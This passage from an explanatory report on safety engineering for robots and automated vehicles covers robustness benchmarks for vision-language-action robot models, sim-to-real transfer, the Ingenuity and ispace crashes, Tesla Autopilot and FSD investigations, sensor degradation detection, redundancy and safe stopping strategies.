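1. On summer images, the recogniser and the joint model can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 2 + 1 = 3% of the time.
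2. On winter images, they can disagree at most 10 points more often, or 13% of the time.
3. The recogniser can be wrong on a winter image only if it disagrees with the joint model or the joint model is wrong too, which gives at most 13 + 2 = 15%.

This is an upper bound, so the true error in winter might be only 3%. Calculating the bound also requires λ, which engineers can't measure without correct answers for the new task.

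That gap matters most when the right answers change but the inputs don't. For example, a network that judges from an image whether a delivery robot can drive over an obstacle might be moved to a robot with smaller wheels. If the images are the same, the divergence is zero. But if the correct answer differs for 30% of them, λ is at least 30%, because any answer to those images is wrong for one of the two robots. The bound still holds, but comparing the images alone would not reveal the problem.

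The bound also counts all errors equally, so it doesn't account for a change in which errors are tolerable. And it assumes a fixed set of inputs, whereas a robot's movements determine what its camera sees next. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of making its first wrong movement at each step, and every movement after that is also wrong because it can't recover. Over 100 steps, it makes about 37 wrong movements on average. If errors had no effect on later steps, the average would be one.

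### A good detector with the wrong error rate

Suppose a warehouse counts stock with a camera system. A person detector lets the software discard pictures in which somebody blocks the shelf. The detector finds 99.9% of people. A miss spoils one count, and the next picture corrects it.

The owner then uses the same detector to stop a robot arm whenever a person approaches. With one approach an hour, and if every miss is dangerous, the system fails dangerously

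1 × 0.001 = 10⁻³ times an hour.

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level. Level d requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. The detector exceeds that limit by a factor of 1,000, although the camera, the people and the building are the same as before. Over a working year of 250 eight-hour days, its rate amounts to a dangerous miss about every six months, compared with less than one in 500 years at level d.

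Assuming that every miss is dangerous is pessimistic, since many people will move out of the way in time. But even if only one miss in a hundred were dangerous, the rate would still be ten times too high. The standard's failure rates were also meant mainly for control systems whose parts break, and nothing breaks when a detector misses somebody. The comparison therefore shows the size of the gap but is not a formal assessment.

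A second detector with the same miss rate would bring the figure down to 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, which only just reaches the ceiling. This assumes that the two detectors miss people independently, but a dark coat could easily cause both to miss the same person. Such a low rate is also hard to verify by testing. If a detector misses nobody in *n* independent trials, its miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million approaches without a miss, or about 340 years at one an hour.

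### Robot models on slightly changed tasks

Researchers have measured the effect of changed inputs, sensors and instructions most thoroughly for vision-language-action models. Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard test repeats the training tasks and changes the objects' starting positions too little to notice. A score above 90% therefore mainly shows that a model can repeat what it has practised.

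When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects or changed the task, the scores of three well-known models mostly fell to nearly zero. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 worked up to about 0.4 units, and it still solved 38% of one group of tasks after objects were moved.

The recordings help explain the scores. In one task, the arm was supposed to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood, and when they put a can of soup there, it picked up the soup. It made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. The model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

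*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven properties of the tasks, one at a time. Later papers used the same test on newer models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The figures for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, come from *LIBERO-Plus*, those for π0.5 from *ΔWAM* (2026), and those for a version of the model ABot-M0 from *RoboSeed* (2026).

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | ABot-M0 |
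|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard test) | 94.2 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 96.8 |
| Camera position | 15.8 | 59.7 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 6.6 | 37.2 | 77.5 | 60.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 | 85.6 | 83.9 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 96.9 | 94.9 |
| Background | 78.5 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Image noise | 79.4 | 76.7 | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| Arrangement of objects | 70.4 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

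The standard scores are within three points of each other and barely indicate the differences below them. Changes in camera position and starting pose reduced performance most for all four models. Changes in lighting, background and noise, which resemble the image corruptions covered earlier, had less effect. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same pattern as typical of such models.

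Geometry may explain much of this. In a darker image, the cup is still in the same place, so the same arm movement reaches it. When the camera moves, a stationary cup appears elsewhere in the image, and a network that learned a fixed link between image position and arm movement reaches for the wrong spot. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the gripper. OpenVLA-OFT solved 59.7% of tasks after the outside camera was moved, but a version without the wrist camera solved only 16.8%.

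The models have improved. Across all seven kinds of change, π0.5 solved 85.7% of tasks and ABot-M0 80.0%, and *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% for its own model. More varied training data is one likely reason. According to *Flex-π* (2026), a Qwen robot model that normally learns from about 38,100 hours of data reached only 78.3% on LIBERO-Plus without that data. But data is not the only factor, because Flex-π scored about ten points higher with a far smaller dataset.

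Newer models can still have a single severe weakness. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model whose score dropped by less than two points when the lighting, background or noise changed, but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which tests changes to the hardware setup, LingBot-VA solved 95% of a group of long tasks in the usual setup, 55% after the camera turned and 36% after the camera moved. Remounting a camera during maintenance could cause this kind of mismatch without any change to the software.

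A model's reported fragility also depends on who runs the test. *ΔWAM* lists two results for π0 under camera changes, 13.8% and, from a rerun, 61.0%. A difference that large suggests that how researchers trained or set up the model matters about as much as its design.

### What the averages leave out

A robustness score depends on which disturbances the test includes. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, including delayed commands and faulty readings of the robot arm's position. The models completed 79 to 97% of the undisturbed tasks and 40 to 63% of the disturbed ones. One of them, π0.5, scored 62.7% on the disturbed tasks, compared with 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus. Neither score shows how often the model would fail in a real workplace, because nobody chose the disturbances according to how often they occur there.

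Blocking part of the view did the most harm on average, leaving the models with a third of the success they had without disturbances. Delaying their commands left them with 48%, and dropping some commands left them with 70%. The effects of other disturbances varied widely between models. With motion blur, one model kept 2% of its success and another kept 69%. π0.5 kept 67% of its success with mild blur but only 0.5% with the strongest blur, so a test with mild blur alone would have been badly misleading.

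Most of these tests change one thing at a time, but moving a machine to a new workplace changes several at once. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) cites experiments in which a model worked under each change alone but failed when the changes occurred together.

Tests of changed instructions are the hardest to interpret, because a model that ignores its instructions can still do well. Fei and colleagues found that rewording an instruction did fairly little harm, but on one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT also did about as well with no instructions at all. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of soup in a familiar scene, its success rate dropped to almost zero, and it tended to fetch the soup. They concluded that the model was largely ignoring the text.

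Ignoring text can't be the whole explanation, because OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 0.4% of its normal level when Chen and colleagues added irrelevant text to the instructions. Perhaps the picture normally outweighs the instruction, as in the models described earlier, but unusual text disturbs the network's internal activity in a way that no training example did.

Zhou and colleagues also define success narrowly, counting an attempt as successful if the required state occurs at any moment before time runs out. An arm that knocks over a glass and then puts the bowl on the stove succeeds unless the task mentions the glass. A model with a high score may therefore be a poor choice for a kitchen, even if the kitchen looks exactly like the simulation.

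### From simulation to real robots

Many developers train robots in simulation because practice there is inexpensive and falls don't damage hardware. But the real robot differs from the simulated one in friction, weight, delays and the look of its surroundings, all at once. One remedy is domain randomisation, which varies such properties at random during training so that the network has to learn movements that work across the whole range. If the range is wide enough, it includes the real robot's properties.

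Training in simulation can work even for difficult movements. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a network that learned in simulation to turn and flip a cube with a five-fingered hand. A conventional algorithm worked out which turns were needed. The real hand solved the cube in about 60% of attempts with moderately difficult scrambles, and in 20% with the hardest ones, which required more turns without dropping the cube.

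Another approach is to measure how reality differs from the simulation. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone called Swift in simulation. They then recorded real flights, modelled how the drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and continued training with these models added to the simulation. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

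Swift's success was specific to the task. Its perception relied on the surroundings looking as they had during training, so different lighting could have made it fail. It had also not learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can sometimes do. These limits hardly mattered on the race course, but they would matter if the same software were used for deliveries.

Training on real robots avoids the gap between simulation and reality but not the other mismatches between training and use. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, trained several models further on a $200 robot arm, using 50 human demonstrations for each of ten tasks. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 54% of its attempts at familiar tasks. When the researchers introduced new colours, objects or numbers of repetitions in eight of these tasks, its success rate on those eight fell from 55% to 35%. With only five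 attempts per task, that is a drop from 22 successes to 14 in 40 attempts, which could partly be chance.

Tasks that required counting caused the clearest failures. The demonstrations had shown the robot how to lift a bowl or press a button one or three times, and π0.5 failed all ten attempts when asked for other numbers of repetitions. On a similar task with a pepper shaker, the models tended to keep shaking and never put the shaker down. A model that chooses movements mainly from the current image would have this difficulty, because the image after the second shake looks like the image after the fourth. It would need a memory of past movements to tell them apart.

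Huang and colleagues also showed how to remove one mismatch between robot bodies. Their arms are cheap and easy to assemble, but the zero position of the motors differs from arm to arm. A motor's raw position runs from 0 to 4,095 over a full turn, so an offset of 100 steps turns a joint by about 9 degrees and moves a gripper 30 centimetres away by nearly 5 centimetres. The researchers measured each arm's offsets and range, and converted all commands into true joint angles. A newcomer then built a copy of the setup elsewhere. On five familiar tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 68% of attempts there, compared with 72% on the original. The cameras and lighting also matched, so the result is evidence only about nearly identical arms in similar conditions. A longer arm would need more changes than converting joint angles.

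### Smooth sand and a lunar cliff

Hand-written algorithms can also be misapplied. Two spacecraft crashed because engineers had not designed or adequately tested such algorithms for the terrain the spacecraft encountered.

NASA's helicopter Ingenuity flew for the last time on 18 January 2024. The team had planned a short vertical flight to help determine its location after an emergency landing. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures. About 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation software could no longer find enough features on the ground to track.

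NASA had designed Ingenuity's navigation software for flat ground with plenty of texture, but the helicopter was now flying over steep, almost featureless ripples of sand. The software had too few features to track, so its estimates of horizontal speed became wrong. According to NASA's December 2024 account, the helicopter probably touched down while moving sideways too fast, hit the slope of a ripple and tipped over. The sudden rotation overloaded the rotor blades, and they snapped. NASA's investigators had no flight recorder or witnesses, so they call this the most likely of several possible sequences.

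This could happen even with a working camera, because a picture of smooth sand contains few details, however good the lens. The inputs did not match those the algorithm was designed for, and NASA had accepted the risk of such mismatches. It had built Ingenuity for up to five test flights, and this was the 72nd. Continuing to fly over harder terrain was a reasonable risk because the helicopter could hurt nobody and had already completed its mission.

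In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first lunar lander. The lander calculated its altitude by combining measurements from a sensor with its own running estimate. A filter rejected measurements that differed too much from the estimate, because a large difference would normally mean that the sensor had failed. On the way to the landing site, the lander flew over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the measured altitude rose sharply. The filter treated this correct measurement as a fault and rejected the sensor's data from then on.

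The lander therefore relied on a wrong altitude estimate. It slowed as planned, but its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and then fell, and a fall from near that height ends at more than 100 metres per second.

According to ispace's May 2023 analysis, the company changed the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021, and its many landing simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The filter, a sensible protection against a broken altimeter over gentler ground, caused the failure when the lander flew over the cliff. The engineers had moved a rule to a route where its main assumption was false. That description is more useful than calling the failure a reasoning error, although the software did draw a false conclusion from a correct measurement.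 A simulated flight over the cliff would probably have revealed the problem.

### Who is at fault outside the design domain?

NASA and ispace made the decisions about their own machines. Responsibility is harder to assign when one organisation builds a system and somebody else uses it outside its operational design domain.

Tesla's Autopilot is a well-known example. It steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. Tesla had said Autopilot was designed for highways with a centre divider and no cross traffic. This highway had cross traffic, but the software let the driver use Autopilot there because it required only adequate lane markings.

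Tesla argued that design limits don't apply to driver assistance because the driver determines where its use is acceptable, as Sumwalt (2019), then chair of the NTSB, reported to the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles*. The argument has some merit. The driver can see the road, has access to the manual and must be ready to take over at any moment. People who use cruise control on an icy road don't usually blame the manufacturer. Developers also can't foresee every unsuitable place, and blocking a function too readily may remove help where it would have been useful.

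But the developer knows the limits better than any driver and can enforce them in every car with one change. Sumwalt noted that such cars can determine their location and the type of road, so Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable highways. The argument from supervision also assumes that drivers pay attention. People are poor at monitoring a machine when they seldom have to intervene, and after a system has worked well on an unsuitable road for weeks, they come to believe the road is suitable. In the Williston crash, the car had detected the driver's hands turning the wheel during only 2% of the time Autopilot was on.

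In its 2017 report on the crash, the NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. The NTSB also found that the risk of misuse remains if such systems don't restrict themselves to the conditions they were designed for, and it recommended such restrictions to Tesla and other manufacturers. Five of the others described steps they were taking, while Tesla gave the answer quoted above. NHTSA, which could have required restrictions, replied that it had no plans to check for them and would act if it found a defect.

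In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot was in a very similar fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, again on a road with cross traffic. After Williston, Tesla could no longer regard this kind of misuse as unforeseeable, and the second crash is evidence that written warnings were not enough to prevent it. Two crashes are too few to show whether Autopilot made such roads more dangerous overall, and an inattentive driver might also have hit the lorry without Autopilot.

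The case against the developer is therefore stronger when the misuse is predictable and the machine can easily detect it. Use on the wrong type of road met both conditions. The user bears more of the blame when only the user knows about the mismatch, or when the user bypasses a safeguard. The warehouse owner who connected a stock-counting detector to a robot arm would bear most of the blame, because the detector's developer could hardly have known what its output would control. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no controls and no duty to supervise, so responsibility falls on the developer and the operator.

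## Detecting a failure in operation and limiting the harm

A driverless taxi has no driver to step in, so its own systems have to detect that something is wrong and bring the car into a condition where it does no harm. Degradation detection checks whether the sensors can still detect their surroundings well enough, and warns a driver or restricts the machine if they can't. It helps against dirty lenses, fog and some perception errors, but does little against a bug or a badly chosen rule, so machines also need limits that work whatever the cause.

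### How degradation detection works

The simplest checks use the signal of a single sensor. The software tests whether data arrive on time, whether successive images differ (a frozen camera keeps delivering the same one), and whether brightness and sharpness are in the normal range. These checks detect a broken cable within a fraction of a second but may miss silent degradation, such as a wet radar cover.

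The next check compares sensors with each other. Suppose a camera and a radar both measure the distance to the car ahead, with independent random errors that are typically 0.4 metres for the camera and 0.3 metres for the radar. Their readings will typically differ by √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 metres. If the software raises an alarm whenever the difference exceeds 1.5 metres, random error alone will trigger it in about 0.27% of comparisons. At ten comparisons a second, there will be a false alarm about every 37 seconds.

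The same threshold is also poor at finding real faults. If a shifted camera makes every distance 1 metre too long, the two sensors' readings differ by more than 1.5 metres in only about 16% of comparisons. Averaging 25 comparisons reduces the random error to 0.1 metres and makes the shift obvious, but it takes 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 75 metres. Comparing the sensors also can't reveal an error that both share.

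A third check estimates how uncertain the model is. Engineers can train five networks from different random starting weights and run all of them on each image. If their scores for a possible pedestrian range from 0.2 to 0.9, the software should treat the result as doubtful. But the five networks usually learn from the same images. If those images contain few people in dark coats, all five may miss one and agree that the road is empty.

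The fourth check tests for unfamiliar input. In a very simple version, engineers record the average brightness of the training images, say 100, and the standard deviation, say 15. The software then flags an image with a brightness of 40 because it is four standard deviations below the average. Practical tests compare many internal features of the network at once. Even these tests can flag harmless images and miss dangerous ones. A purple lorry may be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to detect. If the training data included plenty of fog, the test will pass a foggy image even though the fog still hides a person.

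The software then combines these results and chooses a response. It can warn the driver, reduce the speed, switch off certain functions, hand over control, or stop the machine.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Because bad visibility is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one kilometre in 1,000 has dangerously poor visibility, and the detector raises an alarm on 90% of those kilometres and 1% of the rest. Over 100,000 kilometres it gives 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 8% of the alarms are real, so drivers soon learn to ignore them.

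If engineers make the detector less sensitive, the false-alarm rate might fall to 0.1% and the detection rate to 60%. The driver then gets 60 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so each alarm is far more credible, but the number of dangerous kilometres without an alarm rises from 10 to 40.

Manufacturers rarely publish either rate for vehicles on the road, and most laboratory results are no substitute. The five-image test by Kees and colleagues, for example, is too small to give a rate. To be useful, a rate would also have to come with the warning time, because most statistics would count an alarm half a second before a crash as a correct detection.

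### How early a warning has to come

A car that brakes at *a* metres per second squared from a speed *v* needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) and 6 metres per second squared, that is 900/12 = 75 metres, not counting reaction time. A warning that comes when visibility has fallen to 60 metres is too late for a stationary obstacle at that distance. Even with instant braking, the car hits it at about 13 metres per second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 45 of the 60 metres first and hits the obstacle at about 27 metres per second.

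The highest safe speed for a visibility of 60 metres and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds follows from

1.5*v* + *v*²/12 = 60,

which gives *v* ≈ 19 metres per second, or just under 70 kilometres per hour. The car therefore has to slow down before visibility gets that poor. Slowing from 30 to 19 metres per second at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes about 130 metres, plus the 45 metres of reaction. The warning should come almost seven seconds before the car reaches the place where visibility is 60 metres.

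These figures assume a dry road and an attentive driver. If a distracted driver needs five seconds to understand the warning and brake, the safe speed drops to about 10 metres per second. A car that slows down by itself as soon as visibility starts to fall doesn't depend on the driver's reaction, and it loses little if the alarm is false. Sudden dust clouds and low sun behind a bend can leave too little time for any response, so there is reason to drive more slowly where they are likely.

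### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The US regulator NHTSA is investigating whether the degradation detection in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) comes too late or fails altogether. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. It added degradation detection to new and existing cars through a software update.

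NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. According to the document, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust or fog, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

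The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023 on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix, Arizona. IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) reports that a 71-year-old woman got out of her car in strong glare to help direct traffic after an earlier accident, and a Tesla Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed. Her family and Tesla later settled a lawsuit on undisclosed terms. Tesla filed the required crash report on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, and started developing an update to the detector the next day.

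Tesla told NHTSA that this update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. It might not have prevented them, because an earlier alert can still leave too little time. The figure is Tesla's own estimate after the fact, but it suggests that the company expected its repair to help in at most about a third of these crashes. In the summary that closed the preliminary stage, which has the same title and date, NHTSA also notes Tesla's public claim that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare. At the time, the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the detector update or which cars had it.

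NHTSA next sent a 24-part letter dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of the questions concern the quantities needed for the time budget. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time remains before it disengages. It also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and requests counts of correct, false and missed alarms for two versions of the detector.

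According to the letter, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to make false alarms less annoying, but a silent yellow message is easier to overlook. NHTSA asks for the reasons for the change and for any tests of its effect on drivers. The agency also asks whether public statements by Tesla are accurate, such as the claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe that claim have less reason to watch the road closely in a snowstorm.

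In one question in its letter to Tesla, NHTSA requests emails, test records and explanations related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency calls relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) presents the letter as a demand for the document itself, but according to the letter, Tesla had already submitted it. The document's title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it is weak evidence of the document's conclusions.

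NHTSA has not concluded that the alleged defect exists. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would also require the distance that FSD drove in similar conditions. The number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla described gaps in its data that prevented a uniform search for them. NHTSA planned to examine six further incidents.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon-counting, the individual crashes and "Radar Saves Us". In October, Digital Trends still listed the case as an engineering analysis, which can end in a recall or closure without one. NHTSA appears to have announced neither since.

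### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla's decision to drop radar is the background to the investigation. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons that chief executive Elon Musk gave for it. He wrote that Tesla's vision system had become so good that radar lowered the ratio of signal to noise. He also argued that humans drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

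1. People drive with their eyes and brains, without radar or lidar.
2. Cameras and trained networks can do the same job.
3. Cameras are therefore enough for driving.
4. Adding radar to a good camera system contributes more noise than information.
5. A car is therefore better off without radar.

The first premise is broadly true, but people also crash in fog and low sun, and a machine that copied their vision would share this weakness. Jalopnik asks why a car shouldn't use technology that perceives more than humans can. The question shows that "enough" is a modest aim, though it doesn't refute the claim that cameras are enough. It also undermines Musk's word "only", because other sensors can still be useful even if one set works.

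Whether the second premise holds depends on the conditions. A driver blinded by the sun can lower the visor or move their head, while most car cameras are fixed. Photon-counting could help if it lets the network use raw sensor data that normal image processing would cut off at white. It can't recover detail once the sensor itself has reached its maximum, or when dust blocks the light from an object. Musk has acknowledged that cameras have trouble with small animals on dark roads, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*.

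The fourth premise is the most plausible part of the case, but it only counts against a particular radar and a particular way of combining data. A sensor with large errors makes the combined result worse if the software gives it too much weight, as the earlier calculation for a dirty camera showed. Older car radars measured direction so coarsely that a bridge over the road could resemble a stopped car in the lane. Better radar would avoid the problem, as would software that gives the radar a low weight in clear weather and a higher one in fog.

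Musk may have accepted part of this reply. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays Electrek's reporting, says Musk overruled Tesla engineers who had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. He later conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available. These accounts are second-hand, and Tesla's engineers may have disagreed among themselves.

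Critics sometimes overstate their case too. Fog and dust severely weaken lidar, although Jalopnik writes that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. The claim is roughly right for radar in fog, apart from the effect of water on its cover. Waymo's cars, which carry cameras, radar and lidar, have low crash rates, but they also use detailed maps and operate in selected areas, so nobody can tell from these rates how much of the benefit comes from the extra sensors.

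A camera-only car can in principle be safe in fog if it always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. To do that, its software must detect poor visibility early and reliably, and NHTSA doubts that FSD can. Removing the radar made this harder, because the software can no longer check the cameras against it. The software can still detect mud on one camera by comparing its view with another's, but a dust cloud obscures the view of every camera that faces it.

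### Redundancy and common causes

Two sensors that each miss one object in 1,000 miss the same object only once in a million if they fail independently, like the two detectors for the robot arm. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as heavy rain, the chance of a joint miss is

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. The shared cause makes a joint miss a hundred times more likely. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure.

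Engineers can also use the formula to decide which improvements are worth paying for. A third sensor subject to the same shared cause hardly changes the result, because it reduces only the second term, which is already tiny. If engineers instead replace one sensor with a different type, so that only 1% of misses have a shared cause, the joint rate falls to about one in 90,000. Shared causes can be hard to spot from a parts list. For example, a camera and a lidar may depend on the same power supply or clock.

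A human supervisor is also a form of redundancy, and can fail at the same time as the machine. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the cabin camera does not monitor the driver when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers wear sunglasses when the sun is low, which is also when glare affects the front cameras. Other checks may still work then, but an important check on the driver's attention can be unavailable when FSD most needs an attentive driver. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, raised a related concern with Tesla in 2025, citing public statements that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention", although a system of this type depends on that attention.

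### Safe states and independent limits

A safe state is a harmless condition that the machine can enter after a failure. Which condition is safe depends on the machine and the place. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, unless it is pressing on somebody. A small drone can land if it is not above a crowd. An underwater vehicle can drop weights and float to the surface if no ice or ship is above it. For a car, the best option is usually to stop off the road, but the car needs working sensors and a few seconds to get there.

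A protective stop halts a robot when a person comes too close. Safety engineers commonly assume that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. If the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to detect them and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time and the arm 0.3 metres. The stop must therefore begin when they are at least 1.1 metres apart, plus an allowance for sensor errors. A speed cap reduces this distance and works without any information about what caused the failure. With a cap of 0.25 metres per second and a braking time of 0.1 seconds, 0.36 metres is enough, plus the same allowance.

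More flexible limits adjust the speed to the distance. Or discusses control barrier functions, which keep a machine on the safe side of a boundary. Let *h* be the distance to the boundary. The machine may move only in ways that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. When a robot drives straight at a wall with speed *v*, the distance shrinks by *v* metres every second, so the rule becomes *v* ≤ α*h*. With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the boundary, and at 0.5 metres per second when half a metre remains. If a learned planner proposes 1.2 metres per second at that point, a safety filter replaces it with 0.5, the nearest permitted value. The distance can shrink at most exponentially and never reaches zero, assuming that the robot follows the commanded speed at once.

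The filter depends on an accurate value for *h*. If an outdated map shows free space where a pallet stands, the filter lets the robot drive into it. A review by Or describes a similar failure in which every check passes. The instruction "move to the target pallet" is harmless, the proposed speed is within the motors' limits, and the low-level controller relies on the map being correct. Or recommends also checking whether the information about the surroundings is good enough for the proposed movement. One cautious version permits a movement only if it would be safe in every state consistent with the evidence. For example, if the robot could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 metres from the boundary, the filter should use 0.2. The review does not measure how many accidents such checks would prevent, or how often they would stop a robot unnecessarily.

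A backup controller goes further by taking control of the machine. A complex learned controller normally runs the machine, while a simple program monitors it and can switch to a simple backup, perhaps one that can only brake in a straight line. The program must switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. A delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, needs 0.86 metres to stop, so switching half a metre from an obstacle is too late to avoid a collision. The backup also needs its own sensor, such as a separate distance sensor or a contact strip. Otherwise, a fault in the main controller's sensors will affect the backup too.

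### When stopping is the wrong answer

Stopping when in doubt is a good rule for a robot arm in a cage, but two sets of events on public roads show its limits.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's cars stopped, some in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports Waymo's explanation that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that crossing is safe. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) quotes the company as saying that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

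A backlog can grow quickly. In a hypothetical service, 20 employees who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, with ten requests a minute, cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises the number to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. The staffing plan fails because it assumes that cars need help independently of one another, whereas the power cut causes many to need it at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which could delay or cut off the cars' remote help just when they needed more of it.

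Each stop may have been reasonable for the individual car, but together the stopped cars blocked streets that ambulances might have needed. The commentary from Stanford CIS describes robotaxis that blocked other robotaxis, so staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles every car separately. According to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, Waymo argued that the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals mainly caused the gridlock. That may well be true of the city as a whole, but it doesn't explain why driverless cars stood still at junctions that other cars could cross.

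According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo eventually told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It also announced an update that would let them cross dark junctions "more decisively". The change reduces the dependence on remote staff but removes a human check from some crossings. How much safety is lost depends on how often the staff had corrected a car that was about to make a mistake. The loss would be small if they had nearly always confirmed the car's choice.

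A stationary car can also put its own occupants in mortal danger. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) summarises Electrek's reports on two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025. In Florida, a lorry clipped one in the centre lane at night and pushed it into another lorry. In Arizona, a pickup hit the other from behind shortly after 3 a.m. Both Tesla drivers died. In its filings with the regulator, Tesla reported that driver assistance was verified as engaged in both cars and that their speed was zero, but it blacked out the descriptions of the crashes.

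The reason for the stops is therefore unknown. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* mentions two possibilities. The software may have braked for an obstacle that didn't exist, which would be a perception error. Or it may have stopped the car because the driver was asleep or ill and didn't respond. In that case the software worked as intended, and the fault would be a poor choice of safe state. It is also unclear whether the cars were using Autopilot or FSD, and a report counts the system as engaged if it was active within 30 seconds of the impact.

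These cases suggest a better rule: slow down early and keep enough capability in reserve to reach a safe place. A car that loses one camera can often still use the others to drive to the hard shoulder. It should stop in the lane only when it can no longer steer safely. A fleet operator also has to plan for hundreds of cars needing to stop at the same time.

### What the rules require

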